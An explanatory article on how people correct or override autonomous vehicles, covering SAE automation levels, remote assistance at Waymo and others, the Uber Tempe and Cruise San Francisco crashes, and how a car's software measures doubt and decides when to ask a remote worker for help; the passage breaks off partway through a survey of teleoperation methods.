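# Human correction and passenger override in autonomous vehicles

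## How an autonomous vehicle makes decisions and where people can step in

An autonomous vehicle is a motor vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that can do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The most familiar example is the robotaxi, a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs robotaxis in several American cities. In *Advice, not control* (2026), it reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time to help those vehicles.

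People are given ways to step in because an automated driving system (ADS) can misread the road. A misclassification is an error by the ADS about what an object, signal or event is, such as registering a shadow as an obstacle. The person who corrects it may be at a desk in another state or behind the steering wheel. A passenger in the back seat may only be able to ask the car to stop. How much any of them can do depends on where their input enters the software.

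Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 and published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. California based its own definitions on J3016 in rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The central term is the dynamic driving task, meaning all the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the task includes steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. Because classifying objects is part of the task, it is unclear whether a remote person who labels objects for the vehicle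 is doing some of the driving.

### One school bus, from sensor to steering

A driverless car might be on a four-lane street with no median when a school bus on the other side stops to pick up children. The bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In Texas, an approaching driver must stop and stay stopped.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of software modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, in that order. Perception begins when cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street. The software then works out where the car is on its map and groups the sensor data into objects. A person can correct little at this point, since no human input changes what the lidar measured. But a remote person can look at the same evidence, and sometimes at more of it.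 *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) mentions extra cameras that an operator may fit for that person.

The software must then classify the large object as a bus, identify it as a school bus, and determine that its signals are active. A person can change the label. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's cars and remote staff communicate mainly through questions and answers. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may send a question about which lane they close. The person's answer can also be wrong. In Austin, a remote agent replied "No" to a question about a school bus's active signals, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

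Next the software predicts where everything will be over the following seconds, including whether a bus will pull away or a child on the kerb will cross. It can identify an object correctly and still mispredict what that object will do. Waymo reported a prediction failure to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had stopped or slowed for school buses, then driven on while the buses' lights were still flashing. A software release of 20 August 2025 had changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions, and the ADS sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the path. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

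To correct that error on the spot, a person would have to change the predicted movement to show the bus staying where it is, which would mean the car is blocking nobody. The tools that Waymo lists in *Fleet response* act on answers, lanes and paths, and do not include one for editing a forecast. The person would probably have to make the correction indirectly, through an instruction about the plan.

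Shi and colleagues divide planning into layers. Behaviour planning picks an action from a predefined set, such as waiting or overtaking. For the bus, the right action is to wait. Path planning then draws a collision-free line for the chosen action, and trajectory planning gives the line a speed profile. A person can approve a plan, refuse it or offer another. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says that in harder cases the staff can name a lane or propose a path, which the ADS evaluates before the car moves.

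In the last step, control software turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. A person who intervenes here replaces those commands, so it no longer matters how the software identified an object such as a bus.

Current systems blur these stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model (trained on images and text) for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo (2026) described the same arrangement again in August. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the vision-language part is close to what Tesla and Wayve, a British developer,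 describe in their own systems, though Waymo adds the sensor-fusion component.

The most important detail of Waymo's design for human correction is that the model produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements as intermediate outputs, even though engineers can train the whole model end to end. Waymo says it uses these outputs for validation, simulation and training. Presumably they also help the software use a remote person's answer, because a person can only correct the label "school bus" if the software has such a label.

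### Who must act when the system cannot cope

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels are better understood as specifying who must act when the system cannot handle a situation, although people often read them as grades of skill. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the most relevant to human correction.

At Level 2 (partial driving automation), software steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road continuously and correct the car when needed. If the car fails to slow for a school bus, the driver has to notice and brake, with or without a warning.

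At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task. The person may look away from the road but must take over when the ADS signals them to. SAE calls this person a fallback-ready user (fallback user, for short). A takeover is the transfer of the driving task from the system to a person in the vehicle.

The NTSB, paraphrasing J3016, describes a Level 4 (high driving automation) vehicle as one that does all of the driving within restricted areas or conditions and needs no driver to take over, because the ADS should manage failures and stop safely by itself. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) likewise require the ADS to provide the fallback only at Levels 4 and 5, although it does the whole driving task from Level 3 upwards.

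Equipment alone is not enough to determine a vehicle's level of automation. SAE International acknowledged in its 2021 revision that a Level 3 system may perform some automated fallback and that a Level 4 system may give some alerts to people inside. A vehicle's level can also change during a trip. Bogdoll and colleagues interpret the levels to mean that a Level 4 car stays at Level 4 when it receives advice but drops to Level 1 or 2 while someone has to drive it remotely.

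The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the ADS. A robotaxi's domain might include city streets by day and night but exclude heavy snow. The fallback begins when the car reaches the edge of its domain or when something important breaks. The car should then seek a minimal risk condition, which ends the fallback. The California DMV defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

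Waiting for the school bus is ordinary driving, not a minimal risk condition, and the car should continue once the stop arm folds in. If a sensor failed during the wait, the car would have a reason to seek a minimal risk condition. Stopping can lower the risk of a collision but raise other risks. Tandon and colleagues cite press reports of a driverless car that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

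A confident misclassification may not trigger any fallback. The street with the school bus is well inside the operational design domain, and no part has broken. If the software classifies the bus's signals as off with high confidence, nothing prompts it to stop or to request help or a takeover.

### The people around the car

California's rules define a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle while the technology is engaged. Passengers may summon the car and enter a destination, but they do not monitor the road or drive, even if they are sitting behind a steering wheel. The rules also recognise a test driver, who sits in the driver's seat of a vehicle under test, supervises the ADS and must be able to take over immediately.

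Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle while the ADS keeps driving. Under J3016, this help is given "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage" so that the trip can continue. California's definition mentions both giving the vehicle revised goals, which Bogdoll and colleagues also list among J3016's examples, and alerting the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Remote driving is steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle in real time from a distance. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explained that it had amended both definitions to match J3016 after companies objected to its earlier wording.

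| Role | What the person can see | What the person can change | How quickly the person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | The road, directly and continuously | Steering, brakes and accelerator | At once, with or without a warning |
| Fallback user (Level 3) | The road, after looking up; the request to take over | The same controls, after a takeover | When the ADS asks, within the time it allows |
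| Passenger (Level 4) | The view from the seat and any cabin display | The destination; the trip's end, through a stop request where the car accepts one | No duty to act |
| Remote assistant | At Waymo: live exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car detects, and a rewind function | Answers, lane choices and proposed paths, which the ADS may reject | After a request; J3016 sets no real-time requirement, according to Bogdoll and colleagues |
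| Remote driver | Video and vehicle data over a network | Steering, brakes, accelerator and gears | Continuously, in real time |

Both remote roles depend on latency, the delay before the remote person sees what is happening at the vehicle, or before their input reaches it. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels roughly 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. The delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for an answer, but it would affect every steering correction a remote driver made.

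### Where advice ends and driving begins

Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle processes the human input, not by whether the person uses a mouse or a steering wheel. They group the software into sense, plan and act. Input that goes into sensing or planning is remote assistance, and input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is remote driving. A remote person could turn a wheel only to show that the car should steer around an object, and this would still be assistance if the software treated the movement as a hint about the scene.

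Under German law, which fits this scheme, a technical supervisor may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest a different one, but the vehicle must check the manoeuvre and can reject it if it might endanger somebody. Germany has had separate rules for remote driving since December 2025, and these are limited to five years.

The school bus question is harder to reconcile with J3016. Bogdoll and colleagues note that the standard counts classification as part of the driving task, all of which the ADS must perform. Strictly, then, a remote assistant may classify an object but may not give the result to the ADS. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He suggests that a Waymo car arguably reverts to Level 2 for the tens of seconds it spends seeking help, and notes that J3016 permits such changes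 mid-journey. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) raises the related concern that a situation the ADS cannot manage could itself carry unreasonable risk.

Waymo replies, in effect, that its agents do not monitor the cars continuously and that the ADS can reject what they tell it. This distinguishes them from a supervising driver. The test that Shi and colleagues propose seems clearer about who operates the brakes, but it is less useful for determining who can catch a mistake. They acknowledge that when a remote assistant declares an area drivable, the ADS, though still driving, may rely on that judgment and ignore an object it had already detected. Its collision avoidance is then no longer reliable in that area, and the assistant has to keep watching.

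### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Much public argument about human control runs together four things a person might do about the bus.

Correcting a belief means telling the ADS that the signals are active and letting it plan again. Every later decision that depends on the belief is affected, whether the belief is right or wrong. If the software wrongly concludes that the signals are off, it treats driving past as lawful, and a collision check may find no problem if no child is in the road. Waymo said in its recall filing that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions were fully functional while its cars passed stopped buses.

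Approving a plan gives the person a narrower role. The ADS presents a plan to drive on, and the person accepts or rejects it without having to explain what the bus is doing. This helps when the software has no label for the person's reason for refusing. However, the person may see only the options the software presents.

A stop request is a passenger's instruction to end the trip, and the ADS chooses how and where to stop. The request contains no information about the bus, so a car that has misread the signals could accept it and still drive past the stop arm on its way to a suitable kerb.

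Taking the controls works however the software has interpreted the scene, provided the person acts in time. The person also becomes responsible for the rest of the driving, so someone who takes over to brake for a bus must also avoid the cyclist alongside.

An override is a human input that cancels or replaces a decision the system would otherwise carry out. Taking the controls is always an override. A stop request overrides the decision to continue the trip but leaves every other decision to the ADS. Advice that the ADS may reject is not an override under this definition, even if the car is stopped only to wait for it.

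## How misclassifications happen and how the car detects its own doubt

A driverless car sends a question to a remote person only after its automated driving system (ADS) has detected a problem. Some kinds of mistake are likely to lead the ADS to detect a problem, while others almost never do.

### Five kinds of error

A phantom obstacle is a hazard that the software registers where none exists. Uber's self-driving unit built a one-second delay into emergency braking on its test cars to keep them from braking violently for phantom obstacles, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

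A missed object is one in the road that the software does not register, or registers too briefly to plan around. Tandon and colleagues include an account from a 2024 California hearing of driverless cars that drove into downed wires, and they attribute this to perception. That seems likely, since wires are thin and rarely appear in training data, but the account isn't enough to establish what the sensors recorded.

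A misclassification happens when the software detects an object but gives it the wrong label. Uber's software did this when it labelled a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle.

The software can also label an object correctly but get the movement wrong. Waymo's 2025 school bus recall concerned this kind of error. According to the investigation Cruise (2024) published, such an error was also part of a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A Cruise robotaxi had correctly labelled a pedestrian and the car heading towards her, but its software did not consider that the car might hit her.

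Finally, a car can misread a rule or a social signal. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that was driving at night without headlights. The car stopped, moved forward briefly after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Nothing in the summary by Tandon and colleagues suggests that the car failed to detect the officer, but a human driver would have understood that the stop was not over.

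How much a person can help depends on the type of error. A phantom object tends to make the car slow down or stop, which can get it hit from behind, but a stopped car can wait for a person to respond. When the software misses an object, it has no detection to ask a person about. Wrong labels and forecasts sometimes produce warning signs, such as a label that keeps changing. A misread social signal may produce none, because the car can label every object correctly and still do the wrong thing.

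### A changing label: Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk there. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, with one Uber employee at the wheel to supervise it.

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from a goal that came with its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The software also used the object's tracking history (where it had been), but discarded that history whenever the label changed. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from their observed speed and only while they stayed labelled "pedestrian".

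The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
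| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the lanes from left to right. The software never predicted this path because it discarded its record of her movement each time it relabelled her, and whenever a label lasted, it assumed she was travelling along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that plan was no longer possible.

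The one-second delay then began. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than its limit allowed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, leaving the person at the wheel to act. It did not alert her when the delay started, and the car travelled about 19 metres before it ended. The software would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

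An accurate forecast could have come early enough for the car to stop. The software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was a little under 50 metres from the point of impact. Stopping within the software's own braking limits would have taken roughly 42 metres, calculated from the NTSB's figures and ignoring any lag in the brakes.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance system might also have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

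Uber's test driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet connected to the ADS, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

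The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Even an attentive operator had few ways to correct the software. Uber expected operators to intervene when a collision was imminent, rather than because the software had misclassified an object. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that it showed the changing labels the software assigned to objects.

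Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash when the company made this claim.

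### A misjudged collision: San Francisco, October 2023

Two commissioned investigations provide most of the public detail about the Cruise crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise released both reports, though much of Exponent's was redacted. Neither firm was a disinterested official investigator. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors.

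On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman argues that speeding up may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks.

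A human driver in a Nissan then hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. For almost two seconds, the robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. But its software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own planned route and did not account for what would happen if the two collided.

The Nissan threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi's software had been losing and regaining track of her, and it last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact because it detected something in the space ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

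Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact, roughly when she landed in the lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman concludes from the same figure that the car could have stopped if it had reacted immediately. He adds that it had earlier signs of danger in the next lane. The two positions are compatible because Exponent was mostly describing human reaction times, while Koopman was describing what a computer with good sensors could do.

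The software then misclassified the collision. It determined where the impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before contact. At that point the pedestrian was so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side collision. It therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have done for a frontal collision.

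The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

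The trapped pedestrian caused one rear wheel to rotate out of step with the others. This put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after contact, which eventually made it stop. It came to rest three seconds later. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Before the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, its important errors were about her position, the type of collision and the lane edge on the map. According to Exponent, a better object label would not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

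Remote staff in Arizona had live video and sound within about five seconds, by which time the car was already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Koopman writes that they seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, which is more than the evidence supports. According to an employee's notes, one remote operator described the pedestrian on the hood and another described the car pulling over. Neither gave Quinn Emanuel an interview.

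California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Both crashes involved earlier generations of software, so they cannot show how often robotaxis make such errors in 2026. They are useful because investigators reconstructed what the software registered in each fraction of a second.

### How software measures doubt

In the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software changed its label for Herzberg at least seven times. These changes were a sign that the label was unreliable, but the software made no use of them. Engineers have several ways to quantify such signs.

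The simplest uses class probabilities. A classifier gives each possible label k a raw score z, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all labels j

Suppose an object's scores are 4 for bicycle, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for other. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A basic doubt score is 1 minus the highest probability, or 0.16 here. This score can be too low when the object belongs to none of the listed classes, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and one label may still have a much higher probability than the others.

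These numbers are useful only if they match how often the software is right, a property called calibration. Among all the objects that a well-calibrated classifier labels with 90% confidence, about 90% of the labels are correct. Engineers can measure the mismatch by sorting predictions into bands of similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, summed over all bands b

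Here n(b) is the number of predictions in a band and n is the total. If a classifier labels 1,000 objects with 90% confidence and gets 820 right, that band has a gap of 8 percentage points.

One common fix, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number T before the conversion. With T = 2, the probabilities in the bicycle example become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The label is still "bicycle", but the doubt score rises from 0.16 to 0.37. A car that asks for help whenever its doubt score reaches 0.20 would now ask, though it would not have before. But calibration is an average, so a classifier can be well calibrated over a whole city and still be badly overconfident about people pushing bicycles at night.

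Disagreement is another sign of doubt. Engineers can train several models separately and measure how much their answers differ, or compare different sensors. In Tempe, the radar data first produced the label "vehicle", and the lidar data produced "other" 0.4 seconds later. The mismatched wheel speeds that stopped the Cruise car were also a form of disagreement, but they revealed only a problem with the car's motion, not the person who caused it. Models trained on the same data can share a blind spot, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

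Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. One version measures how far an input x lies from the typical examples of each known class:

d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes k, of √[(h(x) − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ(k))]

In this formula, h(x) is the list of numbers the network uses internally to describe the input, μ(k) is the average of those lists for class k, and Σ is a matrix of how the numbers vary together. A large distance suggests that little in the software's training data resembled the input.

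How unusual an input is does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. A person in a carnival costume may score as highly unfamiliar while standing safely on the pavement. Uber's test cars, by contrast, had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A later one-day count found 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road, though a nearby musical event may have raised the number. People on foot were not especially rare there, but Uber had not designed the software to consider jaywalking.

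The cause of the doubt also affects whether a person can resolve it. A remote person may easily recognise an odd object that was missing from the training data, but may be unable to see an object hidden by fog.

### Choosing when to ask

Once the ADS has a doubt score u for each decision, engineers must choose a help threshold τ. The car asks for help when u is at least τ and otherwise acts alone. Two quantities describe the result:

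Coverage = decisions with u below τ / all decisions

Selective risk = wrong decisions with u below τ / all decisions with u below τ

Coverage is the share of decisions that the car makes alone. Selective risk is its error rate on those decisions.

Take an invented set of 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. If the car never asks, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 1%. With a reasonably calibrated doubt score, three possible thresholds might give these results:

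| Help threshold | Requests | Errors caught | Needless requests | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 99.2% | 0.60% |
| 0.20 | 180 | 65 | 115 | 98.2% | 0.36% |
| 0.02 | 680 | 85 | 595 | 93.2% | 0.16% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20 catches 25 more errors but adds 75 needless requests, or three for each extra error caught. Lowering it again to 0.02 catches 20 more errors but adds 480 needless requests, or 24 for each. Each request takes up someone's time, and Waymo's reported fleet and staffing work out to roughly 43 vehicles for each remote worker on duty.

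If the doubt score is well calibrated and the person always answers correctly, the best threshold is the harm from a request divided by the harm from an error. If an error is 50 times as harmful as a request, the car should ask whenever its doubt reaches 1/50, or 0.02.

The rule is harder to apply to driving. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist may do no harm if the car would give way to both, but confusing a pedestrian with a plastic bag could be fatal, so using one threshold for every object makes little sense. The person asked may also give a wrong answer.

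Asking a remote person for help also takes time, so it suits a car that can stop and wait. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to study the scene remotely and reply. For a fast-moving hazard, the car's default action matters more than its threshold for requesting help, and Uber's default was to suppress braking for a second.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

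Recent evidence from public roads mostly covers what cars did and includes little about the doubt scores behind their actions. Tandon and colleagues (2026) describe software that measures its confidence in detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a route, and that slows or stops the car when it is uncertain. They argue in their survey that this response is too crude for streets where police officers, firefighters and road workers can change the rules.

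The survey's incidents include cars that stopped out of caution in the wrong places and cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In a power outage, others stopped abruptly and forced drivers to swerve around them. Other cars drove through emergency scenes, and one drove away from police officers during a stop, apparently without enough doubt to hold them back. The survey relies largely on press reports and public hearings and does not give the number of uneventful trips, so readers cannot calculate coverage or selective risk from it.

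The power outage also shows that many cars can ask for help at once, which the worked example leaves out. If a blackout puts hundreds of Waymo's cars in front of dark traffic signals, where they may ask for confirmation, a threshold that produces a manageable number of requests on an ordinary evening may overwhelm remote staff.

The school bus incidents are a clearer test of whether a car's uncertainty leads to human help. In Austin, the car requested help and received a wrong answer. The forecasting error behind Waymo's recall prompted the automated driving system to move, with no obvious trigger for a help request.

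### Errors made with confidence

Even at the lowest threshold in the worked example, the car misses 15 errors, each with a doubt score below 0.02. To be sure of catching them all by lowering the threshold further, it would have to ask about all 9,320 remaining decisions, making about 620 needless requests for each error.

A car that asks for help only when it is uncertain gets no help with the errors it makes confidently. More remote staff or faster connections would not change this, because the car never sends a request. The company's log of help requests will also contain few of these errors, so it is a poor measure of how common they are.

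The Cruise crash shows how quickly a car can act on a wrong judgement. The software recorded the impact as a side collision, chose the manoeuvre for that type of collision and moved again before anyone in Arizona could assess the scene. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the car had no malfunction to report when it moved.

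Engineers can program a car to request help after certain events, regardless of how uncertain it is. Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again, because its recent data showed that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Under such a rule, the car would have to ask for help before moving after any collision it detected. Collisions are rare enough that the rule would produce few needless requests, though each one could leave a car blocking traffic until somebody answered. Exponent's comparison with human drivers supports the idea, concluding that an alert driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

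Such a rule works only when the software can detect the event that triggers it. The Cruise car detected a collision, though it misjudged where the impact was. But when a car confidently labels a school bus's flashing signals as off, there is no collision for it to detect.

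## How a remote person resolves the car's confusion

When a driverless car detects its own uncertainty, it can send a request to a remote worker. The fullest public accounts of what happens next date from early 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. The driverless truck maker Aurora (2026) replied, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies were describing their own practices to a critic, so their letters are probably a better guide to what the tools can do than to how well they work.

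### A request from start to finish

The car's software triggers a request for help. Waymo's cars request help more readily than J3016's definition of remote assistance implies. Waymo told Markey that its cars contact staff in ambiguous situations where more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", which means it accepts some unnecessary requests. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean. At Tesla, a passenger can also ask for help and talk to an operator over an audio link.

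Waymo's system matches each request with an available worker certified for that type of task. Motional's cars typically stop, or drive very slowly, before asking for help. Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions while they wait, and the company says that the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before anybody answers. An Aurora truck that gets no reply should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

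The worker then looks at the scene. Waymo's staff have the camera feeds, 3D picture and rewind function described earlier. Zoox also lets its staff hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see what the ADS plans to do next. Seeing the plan seems especially useful, because a worker who is asked whether a lane is closed can better judge the risk of a wrong answer if the screen shows what the car will do if told "no".

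A remote worker may answer with a fact, a choice or a path. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the worker can approve it or suggest another. For example, if traffic has blocked a pick-up area, the worker might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around the traffic instead of waiting for it to clear.

Before acting, the ADS compares the answer with what its sensors currently detect, since the scene may have changed. Waymo published a video of a car making room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The remote worker suggested a path through a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid. The car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room. The worker then proposed a path back onto the street, and the car took it.

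If the ADS accepts the answer, the car drives on and the worker returns to a pool to wait for another vehicle's request. If it does not, the car may stay where it is until the scene changes or roadside staff arrive to drive it away.

Waymo's alert asking staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, but the car is meant to pull over whether or not anyone confirms it. This is closer to what the Cruise car did in San Francisco than to Koopman's proposal that a car should need approval before moving after a collision. Waymo may have other ways to check for a person under the car.

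### Six methods of helping

Engineers have also tried methods other than questions and suggested paths. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the research into six methods according to which parts of the driving software the person replaces or changes. It classes the first three in this table as remote driving and the other three as remote assistance.

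| Method | What the human sends | What the ADS still decides | What the method can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, accelerator, brake and gear commands | Nothing about the driving | Most perception and planning failures, if the connection and the vehicle's controls work |
| Shared control | The same commands | Whether each command is safe, and what to do instead if it is not | Planning failures, if perception works |
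| Trajectory guidance | A path with a speed for each part of it | How to steer and brake to follow the path | Perception and planning failures, mostly in scenes that change slowly |
| Waypoint guidance | Points on a camera image or map | The exact line, the speed and whether to stop | Blocked lanes and unfamiliar layouts, if perception works |
| Interactive path planning | A choice among paths that the software proposes | Which paths to offer, the final line, the speed and whether to stop | Decisions that the software may not make alone, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked van |
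| Perception modification | An outlined region, marked as free space or obstacle | The whole plan | Phantom obstacles and harmless objects |

Direct control is the oldest method. In 1997, researchers drove a vehicle remotely with a joystick, a camera and ultrasound sensors. They had trouble with signal delay and with understanding a street through a screen, and both problems still limit the method.

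Shared control adds a safety check to every command. Most versions use model predictive control, in which the software repeatedly simulates the next few seconds and looks for commands that avoid a collision. If the person's command is safe, the car carries it out. Otherwise the software replaces it. But the software judges safety from its own perception, so if it detects an obstacle that isn't there, it may block the command needed to get the car moving.

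Trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance look similar on a screen because the person lays out a route in both, but they differ in who plans the details. Under trajectory guidance, the car strictly follows the person's path and speeds. In one early design, the person sent segments of a few metres each, and the car stopped at the end of a segment unless another had arrived. Under waypoint guidance, the ADS treats the points as a rough path and plans its own movement around them, so it can leave the person's path to avoid a pedestrian. Shi and colleagues' test separates the two methods in the same way, because a trajectory goes straight to the controllers while waypoints go to the planner.

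In interactive path planning, the software searches for many possible paths, groups the similar ones and offers the best of each group. The remote person only has to choose one, but cannot choose a path the software didn't find.

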